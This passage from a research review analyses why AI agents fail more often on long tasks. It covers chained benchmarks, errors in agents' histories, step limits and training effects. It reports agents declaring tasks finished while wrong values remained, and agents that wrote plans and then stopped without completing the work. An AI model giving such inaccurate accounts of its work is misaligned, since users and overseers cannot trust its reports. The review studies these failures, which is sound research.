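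The selection of tasks may also make the decline look steeper. For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues started from tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100% in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky. If GPT-5-mini's true success rate on each of three selected tasks is 80%, it would complete all three in 51% of runs, even if joining them added no difficulty. HORIZON gives good evidence that success drops when developers extend or combine tasks in these ways, but much weaker evidence about how much of the drop comes from length.

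### Joined reasoning problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) handles two of these difficulties better. It joins existing maths problems so that each needs the previous answer, but adjusts that answer to match the number it replaces. For instance, if the first answer is 809 and the next problem originally contained 4, the prompt includes an instruction to subtract 805. Each problem therefore stays as hard as it was on its own, whereas the chains that Motwani and colleagues built could contain unusual numbers.

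The table compares a model's success rate on five joined problems with the rate predicted from its accuracy on single problems. A model gets credit only if it solves all five. The problems come from AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| Model and competition | One problem | Five, predicted | Five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
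| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

On the 2025 problems, both models did much worse than a constant error rate would predict. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-235B almost matched the prediction, possibly because it had seen those older problems in training. *R-HORIZON* found that models sometimes solved the last problem after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be nearly impossible unless they had already seen the answer.

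A further test with a 7-billion-parameter model removed the links between problems. Success on the independent problems was still lower than predicted, but higher than on the linked ones. Putting several problems in one prompt therefore reduced accuracy by itself, and having to carry answers forward reduced it further. Part of the loss occurred because models stopped after answering only some of the problems. They also tended to use more of their reasoning on the early ones.

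Training on joined problems helped with longer chains, as it had in the study by Motwani and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of eight-problem sets before further training, 8.4% after reinforcement learning on single problems, and 21.4% after reinforcement learning on pairs.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks, although the recent results come from different tests and can't be compared directly with the running-sum figures. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, this gave success rates of 47% and 16%.

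These figures aren't evidence that the error rate stayed constant within a task. The averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the overall success rate even if most failures came in the last segment. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Of the 90 that all six models attempted, there were 29 that none of them completed.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations and uses a reference solver to check how many are solvable in practice. The stronger model tested solved most short investigations but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while the reference solver solved 13. The model's lower success rate on long investigations is therefore unlikely to be due to impossible tasks.

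In trials with 12 to 20 stages, the agent could see only part of its history and had a small notebook. In 29 of its 32 failed runs, it wrote fewer notes than the notebook could hold, so it may have had room for the facts it needed later but not recorded them. These longer trials therefore tested the agent's use of memory as well as its ability to carry out more steps.

In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event leads to another. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, run in the company's Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as high on thirteen-step scenes as on short ones. But GPT-6 Astra's scores stayed comparatively stable when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so how steeply they fell depended partly on the harness. Scenes with more steps may also have been more complicated in other ways.

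## How an agent's earlier errors affect its later steps

As a task goes on, an agent's history may accumulate its own mistakes. If these make further mistakes more likely, step accuracy will fall during the task even when later steps are no harder than early ones. But a record of errors can also help the agent avoid what has already failed. Researchers who edited agents' histories have found both effects.

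### Errors can cluster without causing each other

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of tasks in runs without an error and 33.3% in runs with at least one.

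A hard task can cause both early and late errors, so a higher failure rate after early errors doesn't prove that those errors caused the failures. Suppose an agent gets 2% of steps wrong on half of its tasks and 20% wrong on the other half, and no error affects any later step. It will still get the second step wrong about 10% of the time after a correct first step and 18% of the time after a wrong one, because most first-step errors happen on the harder tasks.

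Failing at a task can also cause errors to accumulate in an agent's history. An agent that quickly succeeds stops acting, while one that is stuck keeps collecting error messages until it reaches the 20-turn limit. To test whether errors cause more errors, an experimenter has to change the history while keeping the task the same.

### Planted errors in the running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier errors affect later accuracy with a running-sum task, in which a model adds one number to a total in each turn. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when the history is fully correct, earlier errors can't be the reason, and they attribute this loss to context length. Any further loss as they add wrong answers is self-conditioning,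 the effect of earlier errors on later answers.

When all the earlier answers in the history were correct, larger models lost less accuracy, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. But the accuracy of these three models still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so larger size didn't cure this effect, called self-conditioning.

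One possible reason an agent's errors lead to more errors is that language models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text. After many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps them learn from examples in a prompt but could also make them continue a pattern of errors.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a causal test of self-conditioning, using text the models had generated themselves, and finds that the effect strengthens with model size. However, the test concerns false statements within a single long response, so it doesn't establish the same trend for agents.

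A model may also respond differently to planted errors than to its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct errors inserted into chains of reasoning. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors, even though the inserted errors covered the kinds they made well. The planted-history test is therefore good evidence that self-conditioning exists, but the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary runs.

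The scoring rule judges each answer from the previous total, so a model that went back and worked out the true total would lose credit. This probably explains little of the decline, because without written reasoning the models could reliably add only a few numbers in one reply.

Self-conditioning can lower step accuracy but not task success, because a task here succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate until its first mistake and a 5% error rate afterward. Its average error rate rises from 1% on the first step to 3.5% on the hundredth, but it completes 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%.

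Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why the best open model's task success fell below 50% within 15 turns. The cause must be something that also affects a model with a correct history, such as context length.

Errors in the context can also make a model's normal accuracy on a problem a poor guide to how well it will do. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two was 0.30 after two wrong answers, 0.07 after five and about zero after ten. After two wrong answers, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A correlation can also be low because a model does about equally well on most problems, so it doesn't measure how much the errors reduce accuracy.

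### Whether reasoning removes the effect

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for completing the task, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The other is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models think about each turn independently. The models' reasoning did not refer to their previous answers.

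Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned (made more errors when their history contained errors) when Sinha and colleagues asked them to think step by step, so reasoning alone does not prevent the effect. But these models stopped reasoning if their earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so the researchers left it in and used a program to write flawed reasoning for the planted errors. Gemma 3 therefore differed from Qwen3 both in its training and in what its history contained, and either difference could explain why only Gemma 3 self-conditioned. Testing Qwen3 with its earlier reasoning left in the history would help to separate the two explanations.

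Wu and colleagues' findings give some indirect support to the training explanation. Their models were trained by imitation to correct planted errors, without the practice on their own mistakes that reinforcement learning provides. The models often repeated a mistake immediately after identifying it.

Reasoning models are still vulnerable to other kinds of error in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 132 difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no earlier solution, 34.2% with one wrong solution and 23.3% with two. Stronger models lost less. On 21 competition maths problems, one wrong solution reduced GPT-5's score from 91.1% to 84.8% and left Gemini 3 Pro's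 unchanged at 99.4%.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and found that new solutions were similar in structure to the wrong one. The models seemed to stay close to an approach even after rejecting it.

This is consistent with the running-sum result because the two kinds of error affect the next step differently. A wrong total at turn 40 doesn't affect which word comes next at turn 100, and the model can add the new number without considering how the mistake happened. A wrong solution to the current problem, however, suggests a particular way to solve it. An agent retrying a failed action also has a failed attempt at the same problem in its context, so it may still repeat that action even if earlier errors don't affect it in the running-sum task.

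Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, but GPT-OSS-20B also did badly with its own. Its accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its answers, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy. Training it to start afresh after finding an error raised its score from 17.5% to 40.6% on ten competition problems where it was shown a wrong solution, still below the 51.9% it scored with no earlier solution. The training also made it worse at using correct solutions.

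### Shorter histories, self-checks and voting

Sinha and colleagues tried three other remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked best. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer as they reduced the number of turns it could see.

Removing earlier turns from the context works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, the next word and the dictionary. An agent that later needed a password from turn 3 would no longer have it. Removing turns both eliminates earlier errors and shortens the context, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the decline was due to self-conditioning.

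The researchers also told models to check the previous total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but this filled their context window, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, because they had shown no self-conditioning to begin with, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

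Majority voting helped only slightly, perhaps because all the votes came from the same model with the same history. Voting can cancel out random errors, but if the history makes the same wrong answer more likely in every vote, the majority may be wrong.

### Failed actions in an agent's history

To see whether anything similar happens in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues searched published notes on failed agent runs for cases where the agent repeated earlier mistakes until the run went off course. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions for assistants with tools), 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop).

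Judging whether a step is correct is subjective in these tasks. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often successful agents repeat mistakes and then recover. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. Its earlier searches may have made this repetition more likely, or it may have lacked a better way to search.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect directly on ALFWorld. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through, then resumed copies of each one from the same state with the same number of actions left. They added one to three failed actions with error messages to the history of some copies, and the same number of neutral turns, with the same number of tokens, to others. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unedited history.

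| Point in run | Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| One quarter | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| One quarter | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failed actions therefore lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns of equal length did. In five of the six comparisons, however, the neutral turns alone lowered it by at least as much as this extra drop. The extra drop didn't grow steadily with the number of failures, although three failures are too few to show what happens after a long series. The results at the quarter point barely changed when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same tasks, but other tasks could give different results.

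The drop caused by inserted errors is tiny compared with the 33-point gap between natural runs with no errors and those with the most. The comparison isn't exact, because the worst natural runs contained far more errors than were inserted, and those errors used up turns, while the inserted ones left the number of remaining actions unchanged. Still, much of the gap probably comes from hard tasks and wasted turns, not from the agent seeing its earlier errors.

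Removing failures had a larger effect in some runs. Deleting the latest failed action raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. Only runs with at least two failed actions could have two deleted, so the larger gain comes from a different set of runs, which were probably going worse. Shorter text alone is unlikely to explain the larger gain, since adding two neutral turns lowered success by less than four points. Some of these agents may have been stuck repeating an action, in which case deleting the repeats removed the pattern they were following.

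Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with an additional reward for making valid tool calls. Compared with training on task success alone, this raised its ALFWorld success from 31.2% to 41.2% and reduced the average share of error text from 8.7% to 2.8%. Having less error text in the history may have helped, but making fewer invalid calls also leaves an agent more of its 20 turns for useful actions.

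### Failures worth remembering

Removing failed attempts from an agent's history usually made it perform worse on planning tasks. In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the slots of a plan, such as a course timetable or a week of meals. They resumed runs from matched states with a group of failed attempts either kept, replaced with a short summary, or deleted. The table shows how often each model then completed the task.

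| Model | Failures kept | Summarized | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3% | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9% | 67.7% | 72.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

The opposite results for Qwen3-8B on the two benchmarks suggest that the kind of failure matters. In a planning task, a rejected course rules out one option, and an agent that forgets the rejection may try that course again. In ALFWorld, the agent may learn little from an invalid action, especially after several failures.

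The selection of runs also biases the comparison towards keeping failures. Chen and colleagues used only successful runs with at least two failures in their history, which excluded any run where earlier errors misled the agent into failing. Their results show that failures can contain useful information, but not that keeping them is best on average.

How much a record of past failures helps an agent can change within a run. In one course-selection task, Qwen3-8B's history contained six failed attempts to fill a slot. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five trials when it had the full record of these attempts, but failed in all five when it had only a summary and in all five when it had no record. By step 27, the summary worked as well as the full record, and the agent filled the slot correctly within two steps. Without any record, it still succeeded but needed twelve steps.

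### Mistakes that remain in the world

In the running-sum task, the model's mistakes change only the history. An agent's mistakes can also change files, databases or orders, and correcting the history doesn't undo those changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that the planted-error experiment by Sinha and colleagues had no environment outside the history for mistakes to change.

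If an agent deletes the wrong file, removing the error from its history without restoring the file creates a situation the agent wouldn't normally encounter. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* therefore distinguishes the effect of seeing an error from the error's total effect. An experimenter can measure the effect of seeing it by changing only the history, but measuring the total effect requires starting the comparison before the error or changing the history and the environment together.

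In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's history and the state of the world separately. They began with 319 AgentCE-Bench runs in which an agent had put a wrong value in a plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with the wrong value still in the plan but different versions of the history. The table shows how many of the next two or three empty or incorrect slots the models got right.

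| History | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, with an uninformative note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, with a note on the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Both the truthful note and the rewritten history contained the correct value, but only the note helped. With the rewritten history, the model had less reason to return to the wrong slot. This explains at most part of the loss. Almost two-thirds of it occurred in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues couldn't say why.

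The note's benefit seems to come mainly from the answer it contains. In a separate experiment, a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. The truthful note was also presented as a user message, which may influence a model more than its own past action does. In real systems, the correct answer often isn't available to put in a note, so a gain of this size can't be assumed.

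In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues tested agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. They paused 65 runs after the agent had written something to a database, then varied whether the database contained the change and whether the history reported success or failure. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed.

| Message in the history | Change present | Change missing |
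|---|---|---|
| Success | 48.8% | 28.5% |
| Failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

False success messages did considerable damage, although success messages helped when they were true. False failure messages led to duplicate work. When a write had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

At the study's stricter statistical threshold, the value of a success message depended on the state of the database in the same way for six of eight models. But the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often less specific, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

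An agent's history can be misleading even when no experimenter has altered it. Agents declared themselves finished in 1,074 of the original AgentCE-Bench runs, and in 393 of these the plan still contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as entered. In AppWorld, however, all 72 writes reported as successful had taken effect, so Pakhomov and colleagues had to create the mismatch between reported and actual results themselves.

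### Recovery after an earlier recovery

An agent might also learn from a mistake by fixing it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop software. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help.

They then paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when the two errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and from 47.5% when the types differed. Comparing these two rates is more informative than comparing the same-type rate with the overall rate of 56.8%, which includes same-type errors.

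Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. But the gap could also come from selection, because every pair starts with an error that the agent fixed. Suppose agents learn nothing from their recoveries, and half of all errors are of easy types, which agents fix 86% of the time, while the rest are of hard types, which they fix 14% of the time. The first error in each pair would then probably be of an easy type, so agents would fix 76% of later errors of the same type and 50% of those of unrelated types, close to the observed figures.

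The researchers' counting method strengthens this selection. If an agent tried repeatedly to fix an error and never succeeded, they counted all its attempts as one error, and that error could never be the first in a pair. But a run with many recoveries contributed many pairs.

Recovery times provide slightly more evidence of learning, but they are open to the same objection. When agents fixed a second error of the same type as the first, they needed no more steps than before in 79.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% when the types differed. But errors of the same type probably take similar numbers of steps to fix, which would produce many ties, and this measure counts ties as evidence of learning.

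A better test would resume runs just after the second error, with and without the record of the first recovery. The course-selection example from Chen and colleagues comes close. With the environment unchanged, deleting the failed attempts made the agent slower or caused it to fail. This shows that agents can use their past failures, but it is only one task, and it doesn't show that agents learn anything more from a successful recovery.

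### When a record of errors helps

The effects of seeing errors range from a few percentage points to more than twenty. These figures aren't on a common scale, because some studies measure completed tasks and others measure correct slots. The studies also differ in what they change. Adding a few failed actions on ALFWorld lowered performance little more than adding neutral text did, whereas removing failed attempts from Qwen3-4B's planning history reduced its success by 23 points. On AppWorld, a false success message lowered performance by 17 points compared with a true failure message.

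A record of an error is most useful while the agent still has to make a decision that depends on it. A failed login may show that a password is wrong, and a rejected course shows that the agent should try another. Once the agent has logged in or filled the course slot, the details of the error matter much less, though the agent may still need a record of the result.

Errors are more likely to do harm when they give the agent no new information, as when it repeats an invalid command. They can also lead the agent to a bad approach, even when the model recognizes the mistake. Starting again without the failed attempt may then help, unless the agent needs information from it. The damage can outlast the run if the agent stores a faulty rule for later tasks, a risk that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

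If the error has changed the agent's environment, the history should record that change until the agent has repaired the damage. A short, accurate note may be enough, but shortening the record is also risky, since the summaries that Chen and colleagues tested often did worse than deletion.

Errors can accumulate over a task, so self-conditioning can make step accuracy fall further as tasks get longer. But accuracy can also fall when no earlier errors remain. It fell in the running-sum task with a fully correct history, and in the table workflows of Nie and colleagues even after the testers had corrected every previous step.

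## Allowing an agent more steps

An agent that can repair its mistakes should benefit from more steps. It may use an extra step to open a page it hadn't seen or undo a hasty action, but it may also replace a correct result with a wrong one. Raising the step limit doesn't make the task longer, so an agent that can finish in six steps may still stop after six.

### When another check helps

Suppose an agent has the right answer in a share q of its runs when it first tries to stop. A prompt to check again leads it to correct a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoil a fraction b of its right ones. The success rate after the check is:

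q × (1 − b) + (1 − q) × f

If f and b are both 10%, one check raises an agent that starts at 24% to 29%, but lowers one that starts at 80% to 74%. With further checks at the same rates, both move towards f / (f + b), which is 50% here. An agent that is usually wrong therefore risks little by checking, because it has few correct answers to spoil, while a good agent needs checks that rarely turn correct answers into wrong ones.

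The web agent that Shen and colleagues prompted to check its work was usually wrong. It used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. It usually had many steps left.

A single check raised success from 23.8% to 26.1%, and repeated checks raised it to at least 28%. Each of the 62 tasks was run three times, so the gains are about four and eight extra successes in 186 attempts, and chance could account for much of them.

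The agent changed its action after about a quarter of the first checks. In one run, it noticed that it had found an address in a customer's address book but had not changed the address, as the task required. But success fell on map tasks, possibly because the agent revised correct answers into wrong ones. Too many checks also lowered success overall.

### Acting for longer or thinking for longer

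Shen and colleagues compared checking with two ways of using more computation on each step. In one, they told the agent to think again before acting. In the other, the agent proposed several actions and took the most common one. The table shows the results of applying each method once.

| Method | Task success |
|---|---|
| No extra computation | 23.8% |
| Longer thought before each action | 24.8% |
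| Vote among several proposed actions | 25.0% |
| One check before stopping | 26.1% |
| One check and longer thought | 26.3% |
| One check and voting | 27.4% |

The differences between the three methods are too small to rank them. The evidence for acting longer comes from tests that applied the methods more heavily. Longer thought and voting each improved results by less than three percentage points when they used about as many tokens as the repeated checks.

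Shen and colleagues explain that thinking only rearranges what the agent already knows, while acting can bring in new information. That is plausible for websites, where the answer may be on a page the agent hasn't opened. When told to think longer, the agent changed its action only 15% of the time, and mostly reordered its subtasks. But the checks also came at a different time, when the agent was about to stop. A check that let the agent revise its answer without opening another page would show how much the new information mattered.

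The weak result for voting also depends on how the agent chooses among its proposals. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested voting with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. On one set of web tasks, voting among ten proposals raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty proposals did no better. On a second set, with longer runs, voting among twenty lowered success from 22.6% to 15.1%. The researchers suspect that different wordings of the same action split the vote.

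Asking the same model to judge five proposals raised success on that second set to 27.4%, and combining ten such judgements raised it to 30.7%. These results come from single runs of 300 tasks, but the eight-point gain is larger than the gain from repeated checks in the WebArena experiment. More computation per step can therefore help considerably if the agent uses it well, and the small gains that Shen and colleagues found don't show that acting longer is generally better.

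The best choice also depends on how long each action takes. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the delay before tools returned results. Smaller models did very well with fast tools by acting more often, while larger models did better with slow tools because they made better use of each action. The existing models they tested didn't adapt their reasoning to the time available.

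### Making an agent continue

Some experiments force an agent to continue, whereas a higher limit only allows it to. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Each time a model tried to stop, they replaced the attempt with an instruction to keep working, until the run's history reached a preset number of tokens.

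As agents were allowed more steps, their success rate usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In some cases it fell from the start. Agents also solved some tasks with a smaller step budget but failed the same tasks with a large one. Li and colleagues suggest that the growing history interfered with answers that had been correct.

However, they began a new run for each budget, so an agent could also fail because it happened to take different steps. Recording the agent's answer each time it tried to stop within a single run would show how often further work makes a correct answer wrong.

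It is also hard to tell when extra work stops helping. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, Li and colleagues put that point at 112,000 tokens, because raising the budget to 128,000 brought no statistically significant gain. But they ran each of the 189 tasks only once per budget, so they could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

Feedback from GPT-5, a stronger model, improved the scores of two models on coding and tool-use tasks, but success still levelled off or fell as the budget grew. This makes it less likely that the simple instruction to continue was the only cause. Still, forcing an agent to continue is a harsh test, because an agent that has already finished can only leave its result unchanged or make it worse.

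### When the limit is too low

A step limit can also stop an agent that is still making progress. The clearest example is in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long tasks on the live web, most of them based on volunteers' browsing histories. In one task, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, confirm on their official pages that they perform certain operations, and list the surgeons in a spreadsheet.

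Each task has about six requirements. A language model judges each one from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all of them. People also judged 120 of the runs, and their verdict on the whole task matched the model's 93% of the time.

The table shows how many tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Tasks completed |
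|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

The paper also gives the first figure as 86 of 200 tasks, which is 43%, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the rise.

With a limit of 100 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 11% of the tasks classed as hard. It reached the limit in 39% of all its runs, so many of its failures may have come from running out of steps rather than from a lack of ability. With a limit of 200 steps, its success rate on 76 of the hard tasks rose from about 10% to 65%.

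The small open model Qwen3.5-9B completed one of the same 76 tasks within 100 steps and no others by step 200. More steps would probably not have helped it much, because only about a tenth of its runs reached the 200-step limit and it often switched between browser tabs without getting any closer to meeting the requirements.

Counting the failed runs that ended at the limit is therefore a simple way to tell whether the limit is too low. Even at 200 steps, Opus 4.6 reached the limit in 29 runs. Jang and colleagues calculate that the success rate would have been 86% if all 29 had eventually succeeded. Adding 29 runs to the 153 successes would give 91%, so about ten of the 29 must already have met every requirement but kept working. These runs may explain why the curve climbs fastest over the last twenty steps, if they are counted as successes only at step 200.

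The results have two limitations. The count of tasks completed within a given number of steps can't fall as the number of steps increases, so it can't show whether further work spoils a finished task. A "step" in this benchmark is also one call to the model, which can contain several actions. Opus 4.6 took one action per call, while GPT-5.4 averaged two, so the same limit allowed GPT-5.4 about twice as many actions.

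Some failures had little to do with the limit. In one run, Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for a birthday weekend in New York and looked up baseball games, but never wrote the summary it had been asked for. In four of the seven runs where GPT-5.4 met no requirements, it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps.

Allowing more steps also takes more time and money. A 100-step run with Opus 4.6 took about half an hour and cost $2.50. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, so the figures don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

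### How training affects when agents stop

An agent has to decide when to stop, and training can teach it to stop too early or too late. Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to imitate its own successful runs on web tasks. They compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that rose from 10 to 30 during training. The table shows task success on WebVoyager, which uses real websites, and on all 812 WebArena tasks.

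| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training on web tasks | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent trained with a limit of 10 steps took fewer and fewer steps as training went on. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained with a limit of five often stopped too early even when allowed 30 steps at test time. The agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 instead began to wander aimlessly.

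A successful run under a generous step limit can include many useless actions, and an agent that imitates the whole run learns those too. In one experiment with a limit of 20 steps, the agent at first learned to treat going back and trying random links as good moves.

As the step limit rose, runs first became shorter and then longer again. Once the limit reached 30, the agent went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. For example, when one recipe page lacked a baking temperature, it returned to the list and found another recipe. Two of the agents were eventually allowed 30 steps in training but behaved very differently, so the largest limit an agent trains with doesn't determine how it uses its steps.

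Searching more widely wasn't always useful. On a recipe site, the agent trained with the rising limit completed 57% of tasks, compared with 26% for the agent trained with a limit of 10. On GitHub, the agent trained with the rising limit completed 45%, compared with 71% for the other. It sometimes left GitHub to use a general search engine when the site's own filters would have worked better. There were about 33 tasks per site, but these gaps are too large to dismiss as chance.

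*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* reports similar habits in agents that learned from a stronger model's command-line sessions. The researchers conclude that training on longer excerpts made agents more persistent, which helped them recover from errors but hurt them on some tasks that agents trained on shorter excerpts could do. For three of the researchers' examples, the table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded, by the number of tokens from each session used in training.

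| Task | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair an old Fortran build | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Write a simple web scraper | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Complete a task in the Vim text editor | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The Fortran build always fails at first, so every success requires recovering from an error. The agent trained on 16,000 tokens recovered much more often than the 8,000-token agent, without needing more rounds. On the web scraper, the same agent often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then broke the program or got stuck making corrections.

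The Vim task is weaker evidence. The researchers treat differences of one or two successes as noise, and the drop from five to three is within that range. The agent trained on 12,000 tokens also did worse than the one trained on 16,000, which doesn't fit a steady trend towards too much persistence.

Chance could explain much of the variation between tasks. When the researchers extended the excerpts from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, some tasks gained 18 successes in total and others lost 19. The researchers think persistence helped on some tasks and hurt on others. But even if the two agents were equally good at every task, chance over eight attempts per task would produce about 30 gains and losses in total, not far below the observed 37.

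Longer excerpts clearly made the agents more successful, but the evidence that they improved recovery from errors in particular is mixed too. The number of successful runs that included an error rose from 61 with the shortest excerpts to 83 with the longest. Successes without an error also rose, from 17 to 27, so the share of successes that involved recovery fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. A manual classification of 36 tasks showed a small rise instead, from 39% to 44%.

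Training on short excerpts first and selected longer ones afterwards seems to help mostly because of the order, not the selection. Continuing with the selected half of the longer excerpts led to 122 successes, compared with 121 for a random half and 123 for all of them. Shen and colleagues also got better results by starting with short runs, although their agent learned from its own attempts.

### Reasoning past the trained budget

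Models that reason without taking actions face a similar problem when they get a larger token budget than they had in training. *Reasoning Cache* avoids this by dividing the reasoning into stretches no longer than those in training.

The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens and then writes a summary of at most about 2,000. The program discards the full reasoning and gives the model the problem and the summary. The model then resumes reasoning and can check the earlier result, refine it or try a different approach. Repeating this 32 times allows about 512,000 tokens of reasoning, although only a small part of it is in the model's context at any time.

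According to the version presented at ICML 2026, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 40% to 70% on HMMT, a difficult maths competition, when its token budget grew from 16,000 to 512,000. The table separates the effect of the summaries from that of the training. The limit is 192,000 tokens in every row except the first.

| Training and method | HMMT success |
|---|---|
| No further training, one stretch of 16,000 tokens | 39.8% |
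| No further training, revises its full reasoning | 50.0% |
| No further training, continues from summaries | 56.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, continues from summaries | 60.2% |
| Trained to revise its full reasoning | 61.3% |
| Trained to continue from summaries | 66.3% |

Without further training, the original model gained 17 points by continuing from summaries, and training added about ten more. Summaries also worked better than showing the model its full previous reasoning. They may have helped because they kept the prompt close to the lengths seen in training, because they removed distracting details, or both.

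Very short summaries gave worse results, and the best had at least two paragraphs. Reducing each stretch to 4,000 tokens also worsened results, because the limit then cut off almost half of the model's attempts before they reached an answer. The resulting summaries contained so little progress that the model tended to start over.

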